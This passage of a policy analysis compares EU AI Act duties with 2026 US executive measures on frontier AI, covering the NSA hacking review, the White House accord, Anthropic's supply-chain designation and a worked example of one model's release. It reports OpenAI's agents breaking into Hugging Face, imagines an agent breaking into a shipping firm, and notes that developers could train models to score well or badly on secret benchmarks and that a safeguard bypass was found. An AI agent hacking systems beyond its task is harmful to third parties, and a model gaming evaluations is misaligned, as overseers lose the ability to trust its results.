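The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the technical criticism that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish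 criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require the NSA to reveal its hacking tests, although an extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days.

### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

Some critics say the administration has created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, made this argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

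However, the law site Just Security points out that the June order invokes no statute. The administration could not lawfully have used the order to impose licences, and courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose them without another legal basis.

Both claims can be true, because the pressure on developers comes from outside the order. A developer can lawfully decline the 30-day review, but it knows the Commerce Department has already used export controls to force two models offline. Many developers would accept 30 days of testing to avoid that. The threat is limited because the department has to justify each restriction under export law, and those powers are much better suited to concerns about foreign hackers than to problems such as a model that deceives American users.

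An informal system like this can act quickly. The US government restricted Fable 5 within days, while the EU has yet to restrict any model. But developers cannot tell in advance what will trigger a restriction, and the public cannot judge whether officials treat competing companies alike.

### The White House accord

After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Trump sought promises from AI companies, as Biden had in 2023. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

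The text is two pages long, signatures included. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
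- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies manage financial risk in a similar way, but regulators set standards for their auditors and can punish false reports. Here the auditors report to the company's own board, and no government body has a role in any of the layers. The AI companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

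The accord creates no legal duties and carries no penalties. If a company publicly promised audits and then skipped them, the Federal Trade Commission might conceivably decide to bring a case against it for deceiving consumers. Trump said he might appoint a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and would soon name an official to lead the policy. He compared the accord to a constitution (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

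The accord may not change much. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The board committee and the outside audit of controls could still matter, because directors who have been warned in writing find it harder to claim later that they did not know. The text also leaves room for legislation, with a statement that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps".

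On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order places no duties on developers.

### Government contracts and the Anthropic designation

The federal government buys a lot of software, so it can influence developers by choosing whom to buy from. The administration used this power against Anthropic, which wanted to limit what the military could do with its models.

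Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the military keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems and can affect contractors that use those products in defence work.

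Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

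The two courts applied different laws, so neither ruling cancels the other, but the rulings reflect different views of the dispute. In one view, Anthropic's conditions are speech that the government may not punish, while in the other they show that the company might interfere with military software, which makes excluding it an ordinary security decision.

The case also affects safety policy. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal, and the government has cleared its Mythos 5 model for use by defenders of critical infrastructure. The administration is relying on Anthropic's safety work while penalising the company for insisting on its own limits. Other developers may conclude that such limits are expensive, although a company with few government customers has less to lose.

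### The administration's reasons for voluntary measures

Trump's main argument is that regulation would slow AI development. On the day of the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The June order describes the previous administration's rules as bureaucratic constraints on American developers. On this view, mandatory testing would help Chinese developers catch up.

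The administration also trusts companies to see the danger themselves. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump told reporters. Some evidence supports this view. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

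Critics reply that some of the harm from developers' mistakes falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said that incidents like these would have greater consequences as models improve. OpenAI's pause is a weak answer to this criticism, since the company acted on its own standards and no rule would make a less careful competitor do the same.

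Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to the scheme's secrecy, saying that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping hacking benchmarks secret is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not justify concealing how a company joins the scheme, how long reviews take or who can become a trusted partner.

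Public opinion is closer to the critics' view. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by the Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

### What Congress may do after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), reports one prediction that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Without needing the president's signature, a committee could demand the unpublished framework, question the NSA about its designations or ask why CAISI stopped publishing.

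Legislation is harder because Trump can veto a bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Transformer, an AI policy publication, concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation has become much more likely but would still need his signature.

Congress already has several proposals, which differ on who should oversee developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Nolan that oversight belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency could publish more of its work, but it would still need the NSA's expertise and classified information to judge AI models' hacking ability.

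Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require model evaluators to have a licence. The Next Web reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

State laws are the other point of conflict. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. Many Democrats are wary of overriding state laws. After the December 2025 order, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to bar the administration from spending federal money to carry it out. A compromise might pair mandatory testing, which Democrats could support, with the single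 national rulebook that Trump wants, but each side would have to accept something it has opposed.

Congress could also build on the June order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities as its foundation. A short statute could make the 30-day review compulsory for covered frontier models and let developers appeal against a designation. The statute would cover only hacking unless Congress added other dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January.

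## One model release under both sets of rules

Suppose the San Francisco company with the 200-billion-parameter model sells it in both the EU and the US. Its annual turnover is €20 billion, and it keeps the model's parameters private. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a testing agreement with CAISI and the White House accord, so it is about as cooperative as a developer can be. The model is unusually good at hacking.

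The company settles the model's size and training data on January 4, 2027. It gives the model to selected partners on May 3 and releases it to the public on June 1. On July 5, the company learns that an agent running on the model has broken into the network of a shipping firm with offices in Rotterdam and Houston.

### Training

Training takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The two weeks for notifying the Commission probably run from the day the company settles the training plan, so the deadline is January 18. *Article 52* of the Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Customers and competitors should therefore be able to see that the rules cover the model.

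In the US, neither the June 2026 order nor the accord requires the company to tell the government about the training run. The order lets a developer ask during development whether its model is a covered frontier model. But Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the company is unlikely to get an answer in January. It cannot work out the answer itself, because the hacking benchmark is classified. The unpublished framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present national security risks, but Nolan's source said it does not clearly define either term.

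The company can plan around a compute threshold, but the US benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly, so it could also flag a much smaller model that is equally good at hacking.

### Tests before release

Under the Code of Practice, the company tests the model for the code's four listed risks, including weapons and harmful manipulation, normally with help from independent evaluators. It must send the AI Office a report on the risks and its safeguards before putting the model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must also go through this process before a significant update. The company could therefore have to repeat it for an improved version in September.

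In the US, government specialists can test the model themselves if the company lets them. Under the June 2026 order, they could have it from April 3, 30 days before the partners and 59 days before the public. The order covers only hacking, while CAISI's agreements cover a wider range of national security testing, before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or got around its filters. Under the accord, an outside auditor also assesses the company's internal controls.

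The voluntary US arrangements may therefore give officials more direct experience of the model before release than the binding EU law does. The Commission can run its own tests only in some cases, so European officials will usually read a report instead.

Nolan cites an Axios report that the US government will hold models submitted for review in high-security environments and that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan takes to mean the developer's employees. If that reading is right, the review would also restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which the AI Act might not cover.

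### Release

The company does not need anyone's approval to release the model on June 1. The EU AI Act requires it to publish a summary of the training content. The June 2026 order and the accord do not require it to publish anything.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets European officials who are worried about the model start a structured dialogue with the company before restricting or recalling it. These powers cover the EU market, so American customers could keep using the model.

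The NSA cannot delay the release, but the Commerce Department might be able to restrict the model under export law. A ban on foreign users would cut off the company's European customers, regardless of the AI Office's view of the model. It might also cut off Americans, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone.

### The break-in

The break-in at the shipping firm probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so under the Code of Practice the company must send the AI Office a first report by July 10. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what such reports contain, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolves the incident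 on September 6, the updates are due on August 7 and September 4, and the final report by November 5.

The first deadline would have been July 7 if the agent had also seriously disrupted the port of Rotterdam. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to trigger this two-day deadline.

The June 2026 order does not require companies to report incidents. Under the accord, the company's internal teams and auditors report to a committee of its own board. The company could tell CAISI voluntarily. If it didn't, federal officials might first hear of the break-in from the shipping firm or the press, by which time the AI Office would already have a written account. State laws, such as California's SB 53 on large AI developers, apply separately.

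The order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This would help if a criminal had directed the agent, but if the agent acted without such instructions, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in.

### What a breach could cost

The EU can fine the company up to 3% of its turnover, or €600 million. The Commission would first have to find that the company had broken its duties intentionally or negligently, for example by skipping tests or withholding information. The break-in alone would not justify a fine. *Article 101* of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments made under the code. If the company appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

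The June 2026 order and the accord set no penalty, but the company could still face lawsuits in the US. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic also warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering. A court might award damages to the shipping firm, which would receive nothing from an EU fine. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no court has yet settled how far a developer is liable for what its agents do on their own.

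| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | US: June 2026 order, CAISI agreement and accord |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the model within scope | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The NSA director's decision, based on a classified hacking benchmark; the company's signature for the CAISI agreement and the accord |
| Who hears about it, and when | The Commission by January 18; the AI Office receives a safety report before June 1 | The government from April 3, if the company agrees |
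| Risks to test | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Hacking under the order; wider national security risks under the CAISI agreement |
| Who tests | The company and independent evaluators; the Commission in some cases | Government specialists, with the company's consent; an outside auditor checks its controls |
| What the public sees | A summary of the training content and a list of models with systemic risk | Nothing that the order or accord requires |
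| Who can delay or withdraw the model | The Commission, within the EU | Nobody under these instruments; possibly the Commerce Department under export law |
| First report on the break-in | To the AI Office by July 10 | No duty to report to the government |
| Maximum penalty | €600 million | None, though victims can sue |

### The same model under the 2023 order

The 2023 order would not have covered this model, which falls well below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two systems look much more alike for a larger model. Training 600 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to exceed both thresholds. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the company would have had to give the US government information on its training plans and security "on an ongoing basis". Until the government issued testing guidance, the company also had to hand over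 the results of any tests it had run on four dangers:

- helping people outside governments to obtain or use biological weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- copying or spreading itself

The EU's Code of Practice, published about 20 months later, covers many of the same risks. Both lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model copying itself, which is on the US list, is one form of the loss of control on the EU list. Influencing events, on the US list, corresponds less closely to harmful manipulation, on the EU list. Still, a company could have used many of the same tests for both governments.

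The gap between the thresholds could also change, because the order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models companies had to report on and to update that definition regularly. But the two sets of duties never applied at the same time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, more than six months before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

Some of today's differences between the EU and US rules already existed in 2023. The 2023 order's reporting rules did not require companies to reduce the risks they found or to report incidents after release, and the government could not use the reports to block a model. A company that had run no tests had no results to report, at least until the guidance appeared. The US has since dropped compulsory reporting, and the June 2026 order replaced the compute threshold with a test of hacking ability alone.

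| Model | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | Yes | No | Probably |
| Ten times the compute, equally good at hacking | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Ten times the compute, poor at hacking but able to help make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁴ operations, equally good at hacking | Only if it matches the leading models or the Commission designates it | No | Probably |
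| The company's model with public parameters | Yes | No | No, because the framework leaves out open-weight models |

The recent change in US policy is clearest for the model that can help make a pathogen. In 2024 its developer would have had to report to the US government, but now the government needs the developer's consent to test it. The new approach has an advantage for the small model with strong hacking ability, since the 2023 order would not have covered it.

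### Advantages claimed for each approach

Supporters of the EU approach say it gives companies legal certainty. The law firm AKD argues in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code get more certainty and less paperwork than those that prove compliance in other ways. The San Francisco company knows in January which duties it has, and they are the same in all 27 member states. But the company is much less sure that it has done enough to meet them, because it sets its own standard for acceptable risk and the AI Office may later object.

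The EU can also reasonably claim to be publicly accountable, because elected politicians debated the AI Act, anyone can read it, and judges can review the Commission's decisions. But the AI Office must keep trade secrets in the company's reports confidential, so the public will see little of what happens to this model. That makes the company's compliance harder for outsiders to check than the rules themselves.

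The US framework is harder to defend on this point, and people who disagree with each other about regulation have criticised it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

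Executive action has the advantage of speed. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a review scheme, while the AI Act took more than three years to pass and longer to apply. But a president can end a scheme just as quickly. A company planning models for 2029 cannot assume that the next president will keep the June 2026 order, though it can be fairly confident that the AI Act will still exist in some form.

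The best argument for the US approach is probably its access to classified expertise. The NSA knows about attack methods that independent evaluators may never have seen, and CAISI can study a model without its safeguards. The EU's AI Office has a small safety unit and relies mostly on documents. For a model whose main danger is hacking, 30 days with the NSA could reveal more than a long safety report. That expertise is much less useful for finding out whether a model manipulates its users.

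US officials can also change the hacking benchmark as attacks change, without asking Congress. The Commission can likewise change the EU's compute threshold without a new law. The US approach gives companies more freedom, since they can decline the review or offer less than 30 days. That freedom may shrink in practice, because the law firm Taft writes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation "may become an industry norm".

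The AI Act and the June 2026 US order also have different aims. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the US ahead in AI. A review limited to hacking fits those aims fairly well. It is a poor substitute for the AI Act's safety rules, but the administration did not design it to replace them.

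### What comparative studies conclude

Legal scholars disagree about how deep the differences go. In *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, Nizza (2025) used software to compare the vocabulary of the AI Act with that of four Trump orders from 2025. One method scored words highly if they were common in one text but rare in the others. The AI Act relied on legal and procedural terms such as "provider", "conformity" and "surveillance", while the orders favoured "national", "promote" and "leadership". Nizza concludes that both sides want safety, trust and accountability but pursue them through incompatible legal forms, and recommends combining European safeguards with American flexibility.

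The word counts are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A law that binds companies will use different words from an instruction to federal agencies, even if the policies behind them are similar. Three of the four orders concern data-centre permits, AI exports and government purchasing. Nizza left out the 2023 order, the US text that most resembled the EU's rules for frontier models, and the June 2026 order did not yet exist. The study therefore reflects the priorities of Trump's first months back in office more than lasting differences between the two legal systems.

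In *The executive order that proved Brussels right?*, Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the EU and US systems have become more alike in structure. The EU had one AI law while US states were writing many. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws was meant to replace that patchwork with a single national approach, partly because it was hard on start-ups. The EU had used the same reasoning to justify a single law for all its member states.

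Scannell sees opposite purposes behind this similarity. The AI Act sets minimum protections that EU countries cannot weaken, while the December order tries to stop states from adding protections. The order would copy the EU's centralisation without its protections. Scannell also considers the order less legitimate, because the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected a freeze on state AI laws only months earlier.

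The point about legitimacy is strong, but the claim about structure goes too far. As Scannell acknowledges, the order cannot cancel state laws, so the San Francisco company must still follow them unless a court or Congress overrides them. States that keep those laws could, however, lose a share of about $21 billion in broadband funds. The contrast between minimum protections and limits on protection is also too simple, because the AI Act does some of both. Under its first recital, EU countries may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it.

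Scannell's argument fits the administration's later proposal to Congress better than it fits the order. The University of Turku comparison describes a White House framework from March 2026 that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models and discourage Congress from creating a new federal regulator. If Congress passed that plan without adding federal safety rules, the US would have a centralised AI policy with few of the EU's protections.

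The Turku comparison also discusses a classification by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, in which markets drive the US system, rights drive the EU's and the state drives China's. Another scholar, Wenlong Li, objects that such labels hide conflicts within each system and the gap between written rules and enforcement. The events of 2026 support Li's objection, because the US, despite its market-driven label, restricted commercial models and the EU did not.

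## What makes the EU and US approaches hard to harmonise

The San Francisco company could avoid a lot of duplicated work if the AI Office accepted American test results, or if US officials accepted the company's report to Brussels. Neither arrangement exists. The six main obstacles are the weak legal form of US measures, different aims, classified tests, a trade dispute, economic rivalry and frequent changes to the rules. A modest agreement between agencies could ease some of them, but removing others would require an act of Congress or much more trust between the EU and the US.

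### The US has no binding rules for the EU to recognise

To rely on an American test, the AI Office would need to know that the test will take place, what it covers and what happens if a model does badly. The June 2026 order settles none of this. Developers can decline the review, there is no pass mark, and the next president can revoke the order. The White House accord is even less reliable for this purpose, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

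The EU and the US recognise each other's tests for some products. Under a 1998 agreement, American laboratories can certify telecommunications equipment for sale in the EU. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) confirms that this includes the cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment. A laboratory in Texas can check a router against European rules, so the EU doesn't need the US to have an equivalent law.

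Article 39 of the AI Act allows a similar arrangement for high-risk systems. If the EU has an agreement with a country, assessors from that country can do the work of notified bodies. This could help an American maker of surgical robots, but it would not help a frontier developer much, because the Act does not use notified bodies for general-purpose models.

The EU has relied on a revocable US order before. In July 2023 the Commission decided that participating American companies adequately protect Europeans' data, relying on an October 2022 order in which President Biden limited how US intelligence agencies use personal data. But that order bound the agencies and gave Europeans a way to complain, while the June 2026 order leaves the most important step to the developer. A larger problem than revocability is therefore that the US scheme is voluntary, and a president probably can't make it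 compulsory without Congress.

A federal law could solve this. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. Developers would report their safety measures and incidents to the director of CAISI, who would license independent organisations to audit them. The commentary calls this stricter than the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which let most manufacturers declare their own products compliant. For frontier models, however, the EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluators, so the two regimes would be fairly close. The EU and the US would still have to negotiate an agreement before either accepted the other's audits.

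### The two sides want to prevent different harms

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, while recent US orders deal with national security and hacking, so the EU's AI Office and the NSA cannot always use each other's evaluations. For example, an NSA score for hacking ability would not help the AI Office judge whether a model manipulates its users.

The two sides also differ on whom they protect. The AI Act protects people in the EU whatever their nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The ban applied equally to an Italian bank looking for flaws in its own systems and to a foreign hacker.

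Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, told Euronews (2026) that such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

The aims do overlap on cyberattacks. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and called on Europe to "pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models and on early warning. She also planned to bring the leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks. The Commission is therefore building links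 with other allies and with developers, which it can do without Washington's agreement.

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the positions of other leaders, including China's Xi Jinping. Four days after it appeared, Trump signed the accord with AI companies, so the contrast was somewhat smaller by the end of the month.

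Governments can share some of the work of testing AI models even if their aims differ. The EU and US could agree on one test of hacking ability, and then the EU could add tests for manipulation while the US added classified tests. A developer would still have to satisfy both sides, but it would run the shared test only once.

### American tests are classified

European officials can't judge a test without knowing what it contains. If the NSA told the AI Office only that a model had qualified as a covered frontier model, the office would not know which attacks the testers tried, how long they spent or whether the model's safeguards were on. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the US protects the classified information they share, but each side still decides what to release.

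In June, the US government did not fully explain itself even to Anthropic. According to the company, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the government after his researchers found the method. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, and the Commission had no official evidence to check its account against.

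### What access the EU got to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing. EU bodies then spent five months trying to get access to Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and starts Project Glasswing |
| May | 30 members of the European Parliament call for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access |
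| Around June 1 | Anthropic offers ENISA a place in Project Glasswing |
| June 12 | The US directive leads Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone |
| June 30 | The US lifts the restrictions, but Mythos 5 remains limited to approved organisations |
| July 1 | The Commission says ENISA still has no effective access |
| September 10 | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

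ENISA eventually received Mythos 5, a later model, but there is no sign that any EU body tested Mythos Preview. In mid-June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared Mythos. But two weeks later the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

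Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos early on, did not get version 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source.

The US ban was only part of the reason for the delay. In June, a source told Agence Europe that the European side first had to set up a framework for secure access (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The company's choices mattered too. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on September 3. Even that was too late for Europeans to find a problem before the public launch.

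ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act, got both models by agreement. In May, Regnier said the Commission would ensure access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August, IAPP reported. The Commission has not said whether the prospect of it using those powers influenced Anthropic. They might have been hard to use anyway, because the company had not put Mythos 5 on general sale.

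Britain got earlier access without a comparable law. Anthropic says the British institute and the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and its statement mentions no EU body. Technical skill and a good relationship with the developer seem to have mattered more than legal power.

The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The US could help by giving European staff with security clearance its scores and a short description of its methods, without revealing the attacks themselves, which it has good reason to protect.

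### The trade dispute over EU digital rules

The Trump administration treats some EU digital rules as trade barriers, so a European fine on an American company can lead to a threat of tariffs. In February 2025 Trump told agencies to examine foreign rules he considered discriminatory, naming the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms' responsibility for content. According to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act two months later.

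The two sides tried to calm the wider trade dispute in a joint statement on August 21, 2025. The US said it would generally limit tariffs on EU goods to 15%, unless its standard rate was higher. Both promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate.

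The joint statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, so the two sides could interpret the promise about digital barriers differently. The statement is also not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) explains. In May 2026 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was still urging the US to keep its side of the deal, according to Corlin (2026).

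The dispute grew again in November 2025, when US officials met Šefčovič and Virkkunen in Brussels to present their conditions for lower steel tariffs (Eunews (2025)). Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reports that Washington would not cut tariffs on steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some digital rules. Šefčovič replied that the EU had "democratically adopted" its rules and would protect its "tech sovereignty".

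AI companies were also becoming part of the dispute. In December the EU opened antitrust investigations into how Alphabet and Meta use their own AI on their platforms. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said he was "disappointed" that the EU had not moderated its enforcement (Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025)). His office then threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named several companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The consultancy Control Risks (2026) reports that the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, called the American tactics "blackmail".

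In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Greer announced that new investigations would examine discrimination against American technology firms, among other subjects (Regfollower). In April he told Congress that some possible actions were "in draft" but that he wanted results rather than "tariffs just for tariffs' sake" (The Korea Times, 2026).

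The EU agreed that month to a "digital dialogue". Šefčovič was willing to discuss the rules but said the EU could not "wipe out" any of them, according to Corlin and Tadeo's *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (2026). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the US technology think tank ITIF, quotes Greer as saying that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever". The paper sets out how Washington could respond if the talks failed.

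The talks were in trouble by July 23, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer said that real dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). Trump announced a trade investigation the next day. He said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission defended the fine as a benefit to consumers. Ribera said the best products should succeed because they are better, "not because they're owned by the company running the search engine" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). No outcome of the investigation had been reported by early December.

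None of these fines was for breaking the AI Act, but a large AI Act fine could provoke the same reaction. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine of 3% would be about $12 billion, roughly 12 times the fine that led to Trump's announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to consider possible tariffs on unrelated European exports.

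It is hard to tell how far US pressure has already changed the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus days before the November 2025 meeting, but the timing alone does not show that Washington caused the change. European companies had also asked for a delay. At the meeting, Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, called for fewer digital rules so that German industry could use more AI, according to European Newsroom.

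Negotiators could make progress by separating AI safety from the dispute over platforms. In the joint statement, they already promised to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity and to help their standards organisations work together. An agreement on testing AI models for security flaws would fit that plan without requiring either side to change its position on Google or Apple.

### Most frontier developers are American

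The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply mostly to American companies, because few frontier developers are European. Many US officials therefore see such rules as a burden Europe imposes on American industry. European officials worry about relying on that industry and on the US government's decisions about it.

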